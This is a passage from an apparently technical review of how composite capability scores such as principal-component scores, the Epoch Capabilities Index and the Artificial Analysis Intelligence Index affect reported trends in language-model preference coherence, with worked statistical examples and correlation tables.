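The lapse rate also matters for that trend, because random answers to questions a model knows could help create it. A lapse rate that falls with size suggests that larger models give fewer such answers. But on the hardest fifth of MMLU, a lapse may reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than an error in choosing its letter, so these figures don't directly measure how often models answer randomly when they know the answer.

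### Replies from the Hot Mess team

Hägele and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the reanalysis, but they have responded to earlier critics. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers move between their technical definition of incoherence and its ordinary meaning. In a comment on the post, one of the study's authors accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion and offers "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the conference listing, the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while a revised version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

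Another critic asked whether to feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9% of that model's error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, answered that this does seem a much better position to be in. He may be right about the risk from systematic errors, but the example also shows that this ratio depends little on how often a model contradicts itself.

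### Long reasoning and larger reasoning budgets

In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues emphasize reasoning length more than size. In all the models they tested, error-incoherence is higher on questions that lead to longer reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that these experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined. Models usually reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern.

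Hägele and colleagues make a better comparison by holding the question fixed. They divide each model's answers to a question into those with shorter and those with longer reasoning than usual. Error-incoherence is clearly higher in the group with longer reasoning. A shrinking denominator can't explain much of this difference, because accuracy is similar in the two groups. The result doesn't show that thinking longer makes a model inconsistent, since a model may think longer on attempts where it is already unsure.

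When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is closer to what Ajayi and colleagues did when they switched reasoning on, and both studies found a modest benefit in most models, with one exception each. Neither study supports treating the length of a model's reasoning as a measure of its capability, because a model also reasons at length when a question is too hard for it.

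## Principal-component and other composite capability scores

Parameter count doesn't reflect differences in training data and methods. Any single test has its own ceiling and faulty questions, and models can be trained to do well on it. A composite score combines many tests, so the flaws of any one test affect it less.

### From a table of scores to one number

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, and tests of common sense (ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and multilingual ability (XWinograd). They took scores from standardised leaderboards where possible and ran the remaining tests with common software, to limit differences in testing method. They then reduced the scores with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along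 which data vary most.

An invented table with four models and three benchmarks is small enough to work through by hand. Model C has no knowledge score.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Score on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 16 | 14 | −45 |
| B | 60 | 52 | 18 | −15 |
| C | missing (filled with 70) | 48 | 62 | 15 |
| D | 80 | 84 | 66 | 45 |

PCA needs a complete table, so the researcher must first fill in any missing scores. Ruan and colleagues use PCA itself to do this for their missing scores, which make up less than 1% of the total. In a common version of this method, the researcher starts with the average of the other knowledge scores as a guess, runs the analysis, replaces the guess with the value that the first component predicts, and repeats these steps until the value settles. In the example, the guess moves from 63.3 to 67.5, then to 69.1, and settles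 at 70.

The next step is to centre the table by subtracting each benchmark's mean (65, 50 and 40). Model C's scores become 5, −2 and 22, so it is slightly above average in knowledge, slightly below in maths and far above in coding.

PCA then looks for one weight per benchmark, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, such that the weighted sums spread the models out as much as possible:

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{w}\|=1} \sum_m (\mathbf{x}_m \cdot \mathbf{w})^2, \qquad S_m = \mathbf{x}_m \cdot \mathbf{w}_1$$

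Here **x**ₘ is the row of centred scores for model m, and Sₘ is the model's principal-component capability score. In the example, the best weights are 1/3 for knowledge and 2/3 each for maths and coding, so model C's score is 5/3 − 4/3 + 44/3 = 15.

The squared deviations in the centred table sum to 5,140, and the four squared scores sum to 4,500, so the first component explains 87.5% of the variance. The other 12.5% lies along a direction with no weight on knowledge and opposite weights on maths and coding. This direction separates model B, which is better at maths than expected from its overall level, from model C, which is better at coding.

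Maths and coding get twice the weight of knowledge mainly because their scores are more spread out. A researcher can prevent this by standardising, which means dividing each centred column by its standard deviation. The weights become 0.61 for knowledge and 0.56 each for maths and coding. The four models keep their order here, but two models with close scores could easily swap places.

### General capability and compute

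In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first principal component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explain about 97%. All eight benchmarks contribute positively to the first component, so the researchers interpret it as general capability. Within each model family, this component is nearly linear in the logarithm of training compute, even for unusual families such as the multilingual BLOOM models and the code-trained StarCoder models.

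Because the score comes only from test results, it can compare model families with different training methods on a common scale, even when a model's compute is unpublished. The researchers report similar results in a separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

They also use the scores to predict performance on harder tasks. If E is a model's error rate on such a task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they assume that

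$$\text{logit}(E_m) \approx \boldsymbol{\beta} \cdot \mathbf{S}_m + \alpha$$

where **S**ₘ contains the model's scores on the first few components. They fit the weights β and the constant α on weaker models and then check the prediction on stronger ones. In this way they predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks.

A coherence study could use the same procedure. Dividing cycle probability by 25%, its value for random choices, gives an error rate that usually lies between 0 and 1. A researcher could fit the formula on weak models and test whether it predicts the cycle probability of strong ones. This would be more demanding than a correlation across all models, which can stay high even when the trend flattens or reverses among the strongest models.

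### The Safetywashing capabilities score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use a principal-component score to test whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety mostly measure general capability. They standardise the scores on each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and the medical test MedQA, and use each model's score on the first principal component as its capabilities score. This component explains 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models.

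The chat models' scores range from −7.56 (Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat) to 4.85 (Mixtral 8x22B Instruct). If all 12 benchmarks have roughly equal weights, the Qwen model averages about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean on each test. Larger models do not always score higher. Llama 3 8B (1.10) scores above Falcon 40B (0.54), which has five times as many parameters.

The share of variance that a first component explains is mostly a summary of how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of b standardised benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share is

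$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}$$

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for instruction-tuned models. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 70.2%, almost exactly the 70.8% share they found for chat models. That share therefore adds little to the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

To judge a safety benchmark, the researchers compute its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score and with estimated training compute, which they have for 21 of the 26 chat models. MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by other language models, correlates at 0.787 with the capabilities score and 0.798 with compute. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, the correlations are 0.621 and 0.615. For these two benchmarks, using compute instead of the composite score barely changed the correlation.

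Several people, including Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and Dan Hendrycks, worked on both this study and *Utility Engineering*. They therefore knew how to build a composite from 12 benchmarks before they published *Utility Engineering*, which measures capability with MMLU alone. A composite would have required results on all 12 benchmarks for every model in that paper, including the proprietary ones.

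The earlier study can also be used to challenge the later one. Ren and colleagues argue that a benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities probably measures capability and not a separate property of the model. Utility model fit correlates with MMLU accuracy at 0.756, higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' data. By that standard, preference coherence looks much like another capability test, perhaps of the ability to read two descriptions and answer consistently.

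Mazeika and colleagues could reply that a model needs some capability to have orderly preferences at all, so their view predicts a high correlation. Both sides therefore expect the correlation, and the expected-utility tests are better evidence of which is right because they check for more than steady answers.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests

PCA works best when almost every model has a score on almost every benchmark. Published results have many more gaps, because old models are rarely tested on new benchmarks and developers stop running old benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new results appear.

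The method borrows from the theory behind school examinations, where students who sat different papers need comparable marks. It assumes that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Cₘ is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Ho and colleagues fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set Winogrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

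An invented example shows how this places models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 73%, while a new model was tested only on a hard one and scored 50%. A third model was tested on both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The example assumes that both slopes are 1 and that the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0.

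On the logit scale, the third model's scores are 2 and −1, so the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult. The old model's capability is 1, the logit of 73%. The new model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 3. The new model is therefore 2 units more capable than the old one, despite its lower raw score.

The result depends on the linking model. If that model had been trained specifically for the easy benchmark and scored 95% on it instead of 88%, the hard benchmark would seem 3.9 units more difficult than the easy one, and the new model's lead over the old one would grow from 2 units to 2.9, even though neither model's scores had changed. Real data contain many linking models, which reduces the effect of such errors, and Ho and colleagues keep only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

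### What the index adds to MMLU

Benchmarks near their ceiling have little influence on the estimates for strong models, because the curve is almost flat there. Harder benchmarks distinguish between strong models and easier ones between weak models, so the index can cover a wider range of models than either MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam could alone.

On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and o1 about 92%. Ho and colleagues estimate their capabilities at 1.60, 1.77 and 2.28, the last for o1 with a high reasoning setting. On this scale, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 is about three times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but on MMLU it is less than one and a half times. The frontier moves about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, so o1's gain of about three points over GPT-4o on MMLU corresponds to most of a year's progress.

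The index does not separate every pair of models that tie on MMLU. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the same as GPT-4o on MMLU, and its estimated capability of 1.81 is only 0.04 units higher than GPT-4o's. The two models were probably close in general capability.

Epoch AI now publishes the index on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slopes with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on the coding test WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

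The current version also gives each model a 90% credible interval, which lets a researcher estimate the reliability of the axis. If a typical interval extends 3 points either side of the estimate, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The reliability is then 0.97 among models whose true values have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only about 0.55 among leading models with a standard deviation of 2 points. That lower reliability would shrink a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.59.

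Ho and colleagues checked the index against something outside its own data by using it to predict time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with typically 62% for single benchmarks with enough data and 75% for GPQA Diamond.

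A composite score still has many of the problems of the single tests it combines. Scores from outside sources often come from different testing set-ups. When a model has several results on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues use the highest, which favours models tested in more ways. They also note that faulty questions can put a benchmark's real ceiling below 100%, although their formula sets it at 100%.

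### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging cancels errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue that even aggregate leaderboard scores contain substantial noise, and they use results for more than 4,000 models to trace its sources. Adding more benchmarks does not reduce an influence that affects all of them in the same way.

Answer consistency may be such an influence. Suppose knowledge K and consistency Z are unrelated across models and each has a variance of 1. Every benchmark score and the coherence measure follow these rules:

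$$\text{score} = K + 0.5Z + e, \qquad \text{coherence} = 0.8Z + u$$

The noise e has a variance of 0.25 and differs between benchmarks, and the noise u has a variance of 0.36. Knowledge has no effect on coherence at all. But consistency affects both measures, so they have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A single score has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 and coherence has a variance of 1, so the correlation between them is

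$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1.5}} = 0.33$$

In the average of many such benchmarks, the noise e disappears and the variance falls to 1.25. The correlation with coherence becomes

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1.25}} = 0.36$$

The composite slightly strengthens the spurious correlation because it measures the mixture of knowledge and consistency more precisely. With 12 benchmarks, as in *Safetywashing*, the correlation is already 0.35.

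PCA does not separate knowledge from consistency, because all the benchmarks contain the two in the same proportions. With many benchmarks, the first component would explain about 83% of the variance (1.25/1.5), slightly more than Ruan and colleagues found. A high share of explained variance shows that the benchmarks measure something in common, but not that it is knowledge.

Varying the format of the tests helps more. Suppose half of the benchmarks use lettered options and follow the rule above, while the other half require written answers that don't depend on Z. A plain average over many benchmarks then halves the weight of Z and reduces the spurious correlation to 0.19. A principal-component score reduces it to 0.21, because the lettered tests vary more and get slightly larger weights.

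The first component would then explain about 78% of the variance and the second about 4%. The second component contrasts multiple-choice tests with tests that require written answers, so it mostly measures consistency, and its correlation with coherence would be 0.77. A researcher who kept only the first component would discard the best evidence of where the coherence trend came from.

Inconsistency probably affects scores on real tests that require written answers. A model that solves a maths problem in only eight of ten attempts loses marks even though the problem has no lettered options. A composite that mixes question formats therefore guards against position bias and difficulty with option letters, but not against inconsistency in general.

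The Epoch index is a safer capability axis than the *Safetywashing* composite if the concern is that MMLU and the preference test share a format. Eight of the 12 benchmarks in *Safetywashing* ask models to choose among given answers, although testing software does not always show these with letters. The Epoch index includes many tests that require code, a number or moves in a game.

### Dependence on the models and benchmarks

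A first principal component describes the particular models and tests used to compute it. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Those correlations are properties of a population of test-takers, and the population of language models changes with every release. Krakauer therefore includes time in his analysis, which covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025.

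The range of models strongly affects how much of the variance in benchmark scores general capability explains. Suppose it explains 80% across all models, and strengths specific to each benchmark explain the rest. In a group of strong models with 30% of the original standard deviation in capability, the contribution of general capability falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.3² = 0.072, while the specific contribution stays at 0.20. General capability then explains only about 26% of the variance. Two composites built from different benchmarks could rank such models quite differently.

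Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. It also warns that benchmarks spanning many years can show inflated correlations when data are sparse, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the index. The first component captures only about half of the variance, compared with nearly 80% in the study by Ruan and colleagues. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in the many missing scores by averaging those of the five most similar models. These choices make the two percentages hard to compare, but newer and more varied tests probably do allow models to differ more in ways other than overall capability.

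The weights also depend on which benchmarks are in the table. Three of the eight tests that Ruan and colleagues used measure common sense, so common sense has a large influence on their composite. The Epoch index has a related weakness. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions.

Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping random sets of them 100 times. The estimated rate of progress at the frontier stayed close to the original, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This is good evidence that the long-run trend is robust, but weaker evidence that individual models' scores are, and a coherence plot depends on those scores.

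They also looked for signs that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they estimated capabilities once from those that a major developer had reported and once from those that none had. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result is not statistically significant. The comparison also can't detect practice that raises scores on both sets, such as general training in answering questions.

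A researcher can check whether a coherence trend depends on the choice of tests by using capability scores from different domains. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index that keep the difficulties and slopes from the full index but estimate each model's capability from one domain, such as maths or software engineering. If the trend appears with the maths version but not with the software version, "general capability" is too broad a description of what coherence varies with.

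### What later components mean

Ruan and colleagues name their second component "reasoning", because it emphasises maths and coding benchmarks, and their third "programming". These names can mislead because PCA makes every later component uncorrelated with the first. A high score on the second means that a model does better on the emphasised benchmarks than its general score would predict, not that it reasons well in absolute terms. A weak model can therefore score higher on this component than a strong one.

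In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component has positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or completes office tasks, and negative weights for tests of vision and advanced maths. The five models with the highest scores on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the article calls it "Claudiness". The five with the lowest scores are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini.

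This component is only slightly larger than what random data of the same shape would produce. But it fits Anthropic's publicly known focus on coding agents. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their model. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

The article discusses two possible explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional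 at advanced maths.

How far a coherence trend can be extrapolated depends on why coherence rises with the composite score. If one ability drives both benchmark scores and coherence, whatever raises the composite should also raise coherence. If coherence rises because developers separately train models to answer consistently, the trend could end as soon as they stop, even if the composite keeps rising.

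Later components can also reveal a developer's influence. Suppose Claude models are more coherent than other models with the same general score. The difference would look like scatter on a plot of coherence against the first component, but coherence would also correlate with Claudiness. Anthropic's post-training could explain both the coherence and the skill at office tasks, so the correlation would not show that one produces the other.

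With about twenty models, a researcher can't safely test many components for a correlation with coherence. Even if coherence were unrelated to all of the first five, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one correlation was significant at the 5% level. A researcher should therefore decide which components to test before looking at the coherence results.

### Kearns's critique and alternative

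If a composite capability score mostly tracks model size, plotting preference coherence against it would be much the same as plotting coherence against size. Kearns (2025) raises this objection to both PCA and factor analysis, a related method from psychology, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Both methods reduce many test scores to a few underlying abilities, but only factor analysis gives each test its own error term. Because PCA lacks this term, the quirks of individual tests can end up in its capability scores.

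In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns analyzed results for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In a typical run, the first principal component explained 76% of the variance, and parameter count explained about 53% of the variation in that component. An ordinary factor analysis also produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance shared by the subtasks. Parameter count explained about 47% of the variation in that factor.

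His alternative, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the model explicitly:

$$\mathbf{F}_m = \mathbf{w}\log n_m + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_m, \qquad \mathbf{B}'_m = \mathbf{L}\mathbf{F}_m + \mathbf{e}_m$$

nₘ is the parameter count of model m, and **F**ₘ contains its scores on five capabilities. The weights **w** set how much each capability rises or falls with size, and **ε**ₘ is the part that size doesn't explain. The loadings **L** convert capabilities into subtask scores **B**′ₘ, which are corrected for guessing and put on the logit scale. **e**ₘ contains a separate error for each subtask.

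In this model, three sizeable factors replace the dominant one and account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the apparent general factor was a proxy for size.

That conclusion goes further than his results. He also fitted a model on the logit scale without using size, and its three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) as in the model that used size. The change of scale was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. Size still explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the new factors.

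Model size explains only part of what the subtasks have in common. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from every subtask, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some models are better than others of the same size across many tasks, as we would expect if data and training methods matter.

Adding language-model size to the statistical model improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh fit against the number of adjustable values, but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit. The improvement in the two criteria may show little more than that a language model's size helps predict its scores.

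Kearns also tested whether his capability scores predict new tasks better than principal components do. He left out one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of that subtask's scores and predicted the highest 20%. His method had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 subtasks. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

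The difference between his method and PCA is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from one subtask, on working out the timing of events. Without that subtask, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. A paired comparison would suit these data better because it matches the two errors for each subtask, and it would give a p-value of about 0.18. The errors for parameter count alone are much larger, which is a stronger result and suggests that both composites contain useful information that parameter count lacks.

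For a coherence study, the useful part of the critique is the moderate correlation between composites and size. If parameter count explains 53% of the variation in a composite, the two have a correlation of about 0.73. Suppose coherence correlated with the composite at 0.756, as Mazeika and colleagues found with MMLU. The formula that limits a trend with size would then allow a correlation between coherence and size anywhere from about 0.10 to almost 1. A researcher who reports only the composite doesn't show where in that range the correlation falls, but could narrow the range by including parameter count in the same regression for the open models.

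The structured capabilities model does not solve the problem of answer consistency. All 19 subtasks have lettered options, and the leaderboard's software counts a model's most probable letter as its answer. Kearns gives each subtask its own error term, which can absorb that subtask's quirks, but a tendency to favor certain letters across all 19 would end up in the capability scores.

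## One set of choices plotted against seven capability measures

The most direct way to see how the capability measure affects a coherence trend is to change the measure while keeping the preference data fixed. Wang and colleagues did this in 2026 with choices they collected from 20 models. They calculated each model's cycle probability and correlated it with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and then with six other measures.

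The study's sample shares only two models with that of Mazeika and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its text gives the number of providers as eight, but its table of models lists ten, including Meta, OpenAI, Moonshot and MiniMax. The models also chose between pieces of work rather than between things like kayaks and asteroids.

### Questions and work tasks

Half of the choices are between questions. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting, factual lookup and relationship advice. They added 20 "leisure" questions, written to draw out the kind of text models produce when told to write about anything they like. Each of the 20 groups contains one question per category, and a model compares all 45 pairs in each group, or 900 pairs in total. For each pair, the model names the question it prefers and then answers that question.

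The other half are between tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. The researchers used 180 tasks, 20 from each of nine economic sectors, and formed 720 pairs from them. The models only had to begin the chosen task, because the researchers cut off the output at 300 tokens.

The researchers seem to have asked about each pair only once, at temperature 1 and in random order, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked 20 times. A single stray answer can therefore create a cycle of preferences in the new data, because there is no majority vote to correct it.

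The leisure questions also affect the count. Nearly every model chooses them most often, and an option that always wins can't be part of a cycle. In each group of ten, 36 of the 120 trios include the leisure question. A model that always chose it and otherwise chose at random would have a cycle probability of 17.5%, compared with 25% for entirely random choices. So one strong preference can make a model look fairly coherent on the Quora questions. The GDPval tasks have no category designed to appeal to models.

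### What the Intelligence Index combines

Artificial Analysis is a company that benchmarks language models and publishes the results. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests, which the company runs itself under standard conditions.

The tests in the index change often, so a score means little without the version number. Wang and colleagues don't give one, but their scores almost certainly come from version 4.0, which ran from January to June 2026. Their highest score is 57, for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 that June, the best model then available, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56.

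Version 4.0 had four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* lists the version's ten tests, which include work in a computer terminal, scientific programming, physics research problems, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond is also one of the study's six alternative measures. Another of the ten, GDPval-AA, uses GDPval tasks, so when the models choose between GDPval tasks, the index partly measures how well they do those tasks.

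Switching to version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The score fell because the tests were harder, not because any model had become weaker. Smaller revisions also change the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight rise in scores after an update that mainly improved the grading.

By version 5.0.1, dated November 2026, none of the ten original tests remains in its original form. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for that version and shows that GPQA Diamond left the index in September. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 26.0 on version 5.0. Wang and colleagues give an earlier Mistral Large a score of 23. Because the tests changed, readers can't tell from the 3-point gap which model is better, or by how much. Anyone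 adding new models to the coherence plot would need scores for all the models, old and new, from one version. The Epoch index is easier to extend because it keeps old and new models on one scale.

The score also depends on how much a model reasons before answering. GPT-5.2 scored 50 at its highest reasoning setting when version 4.0 appeared, but Wang and colleagues list it at 47 with adaptive reasoning, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons. They matched the scores on both Artificial Analysis indices to the settings in their experiments. They don't describe doing this for the other measures, so a model's GPQA score might have been measured with reasoning on even if its preference test was run with reasoning off.

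### The seven correlations

Besides the Epoch index and GPQA Diamond, the alternatives include two ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The second adjusts for style, so long or neatly formatted answers gain less of an advantage. The last two measures are a model's release date and the Artificial Analysis Coding Index. The table shows each measure's Pearson correlation with the logarithm of cycle probability, followed by the Spearman correlation in brackets.

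| Capability measure | Models | Quora questions | GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 20 | −0.67 (−0.65) | shown only in a plot |
| LMArena rating | 20 | −0.70 (−0.63) | −0.48 (−0.44) |
| LMArena, style-controlled | 20 | −0.74 (−0.69) | −0.55 (−0.56) |
| Epoch index | 16 | −0.79 (−0.76) | −0.63 (−0.69) |
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | −0.82 (−0.82) | −0.63 (−0.70) |
| Release date | 20 | −0.69 (−0.57) | −0.41 (−0.45) |
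| Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 (−0.59) | −0.62 (−0.62) |

Every correlation is negative, so more capable or newer models choose in circles less often. The LMArena rating is the most useful check on the Intelligence Index because it is based on people's votes instead of test answers and, of the six alternatives, it orders the 20 models least like the index does (Spearman correlation 0.75). It still gives nearly the same trend on the Quora questions, so the trend doesn't depend on the particular tests that Artificial Analysis chose.

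The size of the trend is much less certain than its direction. With 20 models, the approximate 95% range for the correlation of −0.67 is −0.86 to −0.32, which contains all seven Quora values. It also contains −0.787, the correlation that Mazeika and colleagues found between cycle probability and MMLU accuracy, so the newer study is not evidence that the trend is weaker for recent models. On the GDPval tasks, the range for release date is −0.72 to 0.04, which includes zero.

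Wang and colleagues write that they have too few models to say which of the seven measures fits best, and they don't claim that any of them causes the trend. The seven don't include MMLU, parameter count or training compute, so readers can't see from the study how its data would look plotted against the measures used in the earlier work.

### Why GPQA Diamond comes out ahead

Epoch AI, which supplied the GPQA Diamond and Epoch index scores, has neither score for Grok 4.1, Qwen3.5 27B, Mistral Large or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a fifth model has no GPQA Diamond score. Because these two columns cover a different sample of models, the table doesn't show that they measure capability best or that the Intelligence Index understates the trend.

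The published figures show that the sample probably matters a good deal. On ranks, the Intelligence Index and GPQA Diamond have a correlation of 0.97, which must come from the 15 models that have both scores. Among those models, GPQA Diamond has a correlation of −0.82 with cycle probability. The formula that earlier limited the trend with model size then gives the range for the Intelligence Index on the same 15 models:

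$$-0.82 \times 0.97 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.82^2)(1-0.97^2)}$$

This ranges from −0.93 to −0.66. The Intelligence Index's value on those 15 models must therefore be at least as strong as its −0.65 on all 20. If it were near the middle of the range, at −0.80, the two measures would barely differ.

The four named missing models score between 21 and 37 on the Intelligence Index, near the middle, so leaving them out increases the spread of scores by only about 5%. That wider spread alone would strengthen a correlation of −0.67 to about −0.69. If the missing models explain the rest of the increase in strength, they must lie well away from the trend line. Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have a strong position bias, which would put them above it.

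The answer format could also favour GPQA Diamond, the only one of the seven measures that consists entirely of lettered choices, as the preference test does. The GDPval results are a rough test of this, because position bias is larger there and a shared format should therefore help GPQA Diamond more. Yet GPQA Diamond and the Coding Index have almost the same Pearson correlation on those tasks, −0.63 and −0.62, though the gap is wider on ranks. The Epoch index, which mixes many formats, also does about as well as GPQA Diamond in both columns. Shared format may contribute something, but the results in the table can be explained without it.

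### Release date as a rival explanation

On the Quora questions, release date predicts cycle probability as well as the Intelligence Index does (−0.69 against −0.67), although release date doesn't measure capability. Newer models are usually more capable, but training methods and the use of reasoning also changed over the same period.

The partial correlation estimates how much of the trend would remain among models of the same age. Wang and colleagues report Spearman correlations between 0.75 and 0.97 for the Intelligence Index with the other six measures, so its correlation with release date is in that range. Based on the Spearman figures, the partial correlation between the index and cycle probability is between −0.38 and −0.49. With Pearson's r, and assuming the same range for the correlation between index and date, it is between −0.32 and zero. In a sample of 20, a partial correlation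 would have to be about −0.46 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level.

The rank figures give some support for capability over age, but not enough to settle the matter, and the Pearson figures give none. Wang and colleagues generally prefer Pearson's r because it accounts for the size of the differences. On that measure, their data can't separate capability from whatever else changed between 2024 and 2026.

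Reasoning is an obvious candidate for what changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that faster progress on its index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' sample, nine models always reason before they answer, two choose whether to, and nine don't reason. The eleven that can reason average 42 on the Intelligence Index, and the other nine average 26. The eleven also have much less position bias, which lowers the number of circles. The overall trend could therefore partly reflect a difference between models that can reason and those that don't.

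DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 show how such a comparison might work. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, so they have the same number of parameters, but R1 scores 27 on the Intelligence Index and V3 scores 16. R1 has less than half of V3's position bias on the Quora questions. On the GDPval tasks, both have very little, and V3 has less. If R1 also has fewer circles on both sets, the difference can't be due to size.

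However, if developers make models more capable every year and capability does make choices more coherent, controlling for release date removes part of capability's real effect. Small models released in 2026 would be more informative than this statistical adjustment, because they are new but not highly capable.

### Leaving out models with strong position bias

Wang and colleagues estimate position bias with a Bradley–Terry model, the logistic counterpart of the Thurstonian model. Like the additive model of GPT-4o's choice between money and a car, it includes a term α for the pull towards whichever option comes first. A negative α means a pull towards the second option. They report α on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one.

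Some of the biases are very large. Llama 3.3 70B has an α of 964 on the GDPval tasks, so if two tasks were equally attractive, it would choose the first about 257 times as often as the second. To see how such a bias affects the probability of a cycle, suppose a model prefers x to y by 200 Elo points and y to z by another 200, and it sees each pair once, in random order.

| Position bias (Elo) | Cycle probability |
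|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% |
| 200 | 14.3% |
| 400 | 21.0% |
| 964 | 25.0% |

The preferences are the same in every row and contain no cycles. With Llama 3.3 70B's bias, the number of cycles is indistinguishable from what coin flips would produce, and it can't be used to infer the model's preferences.

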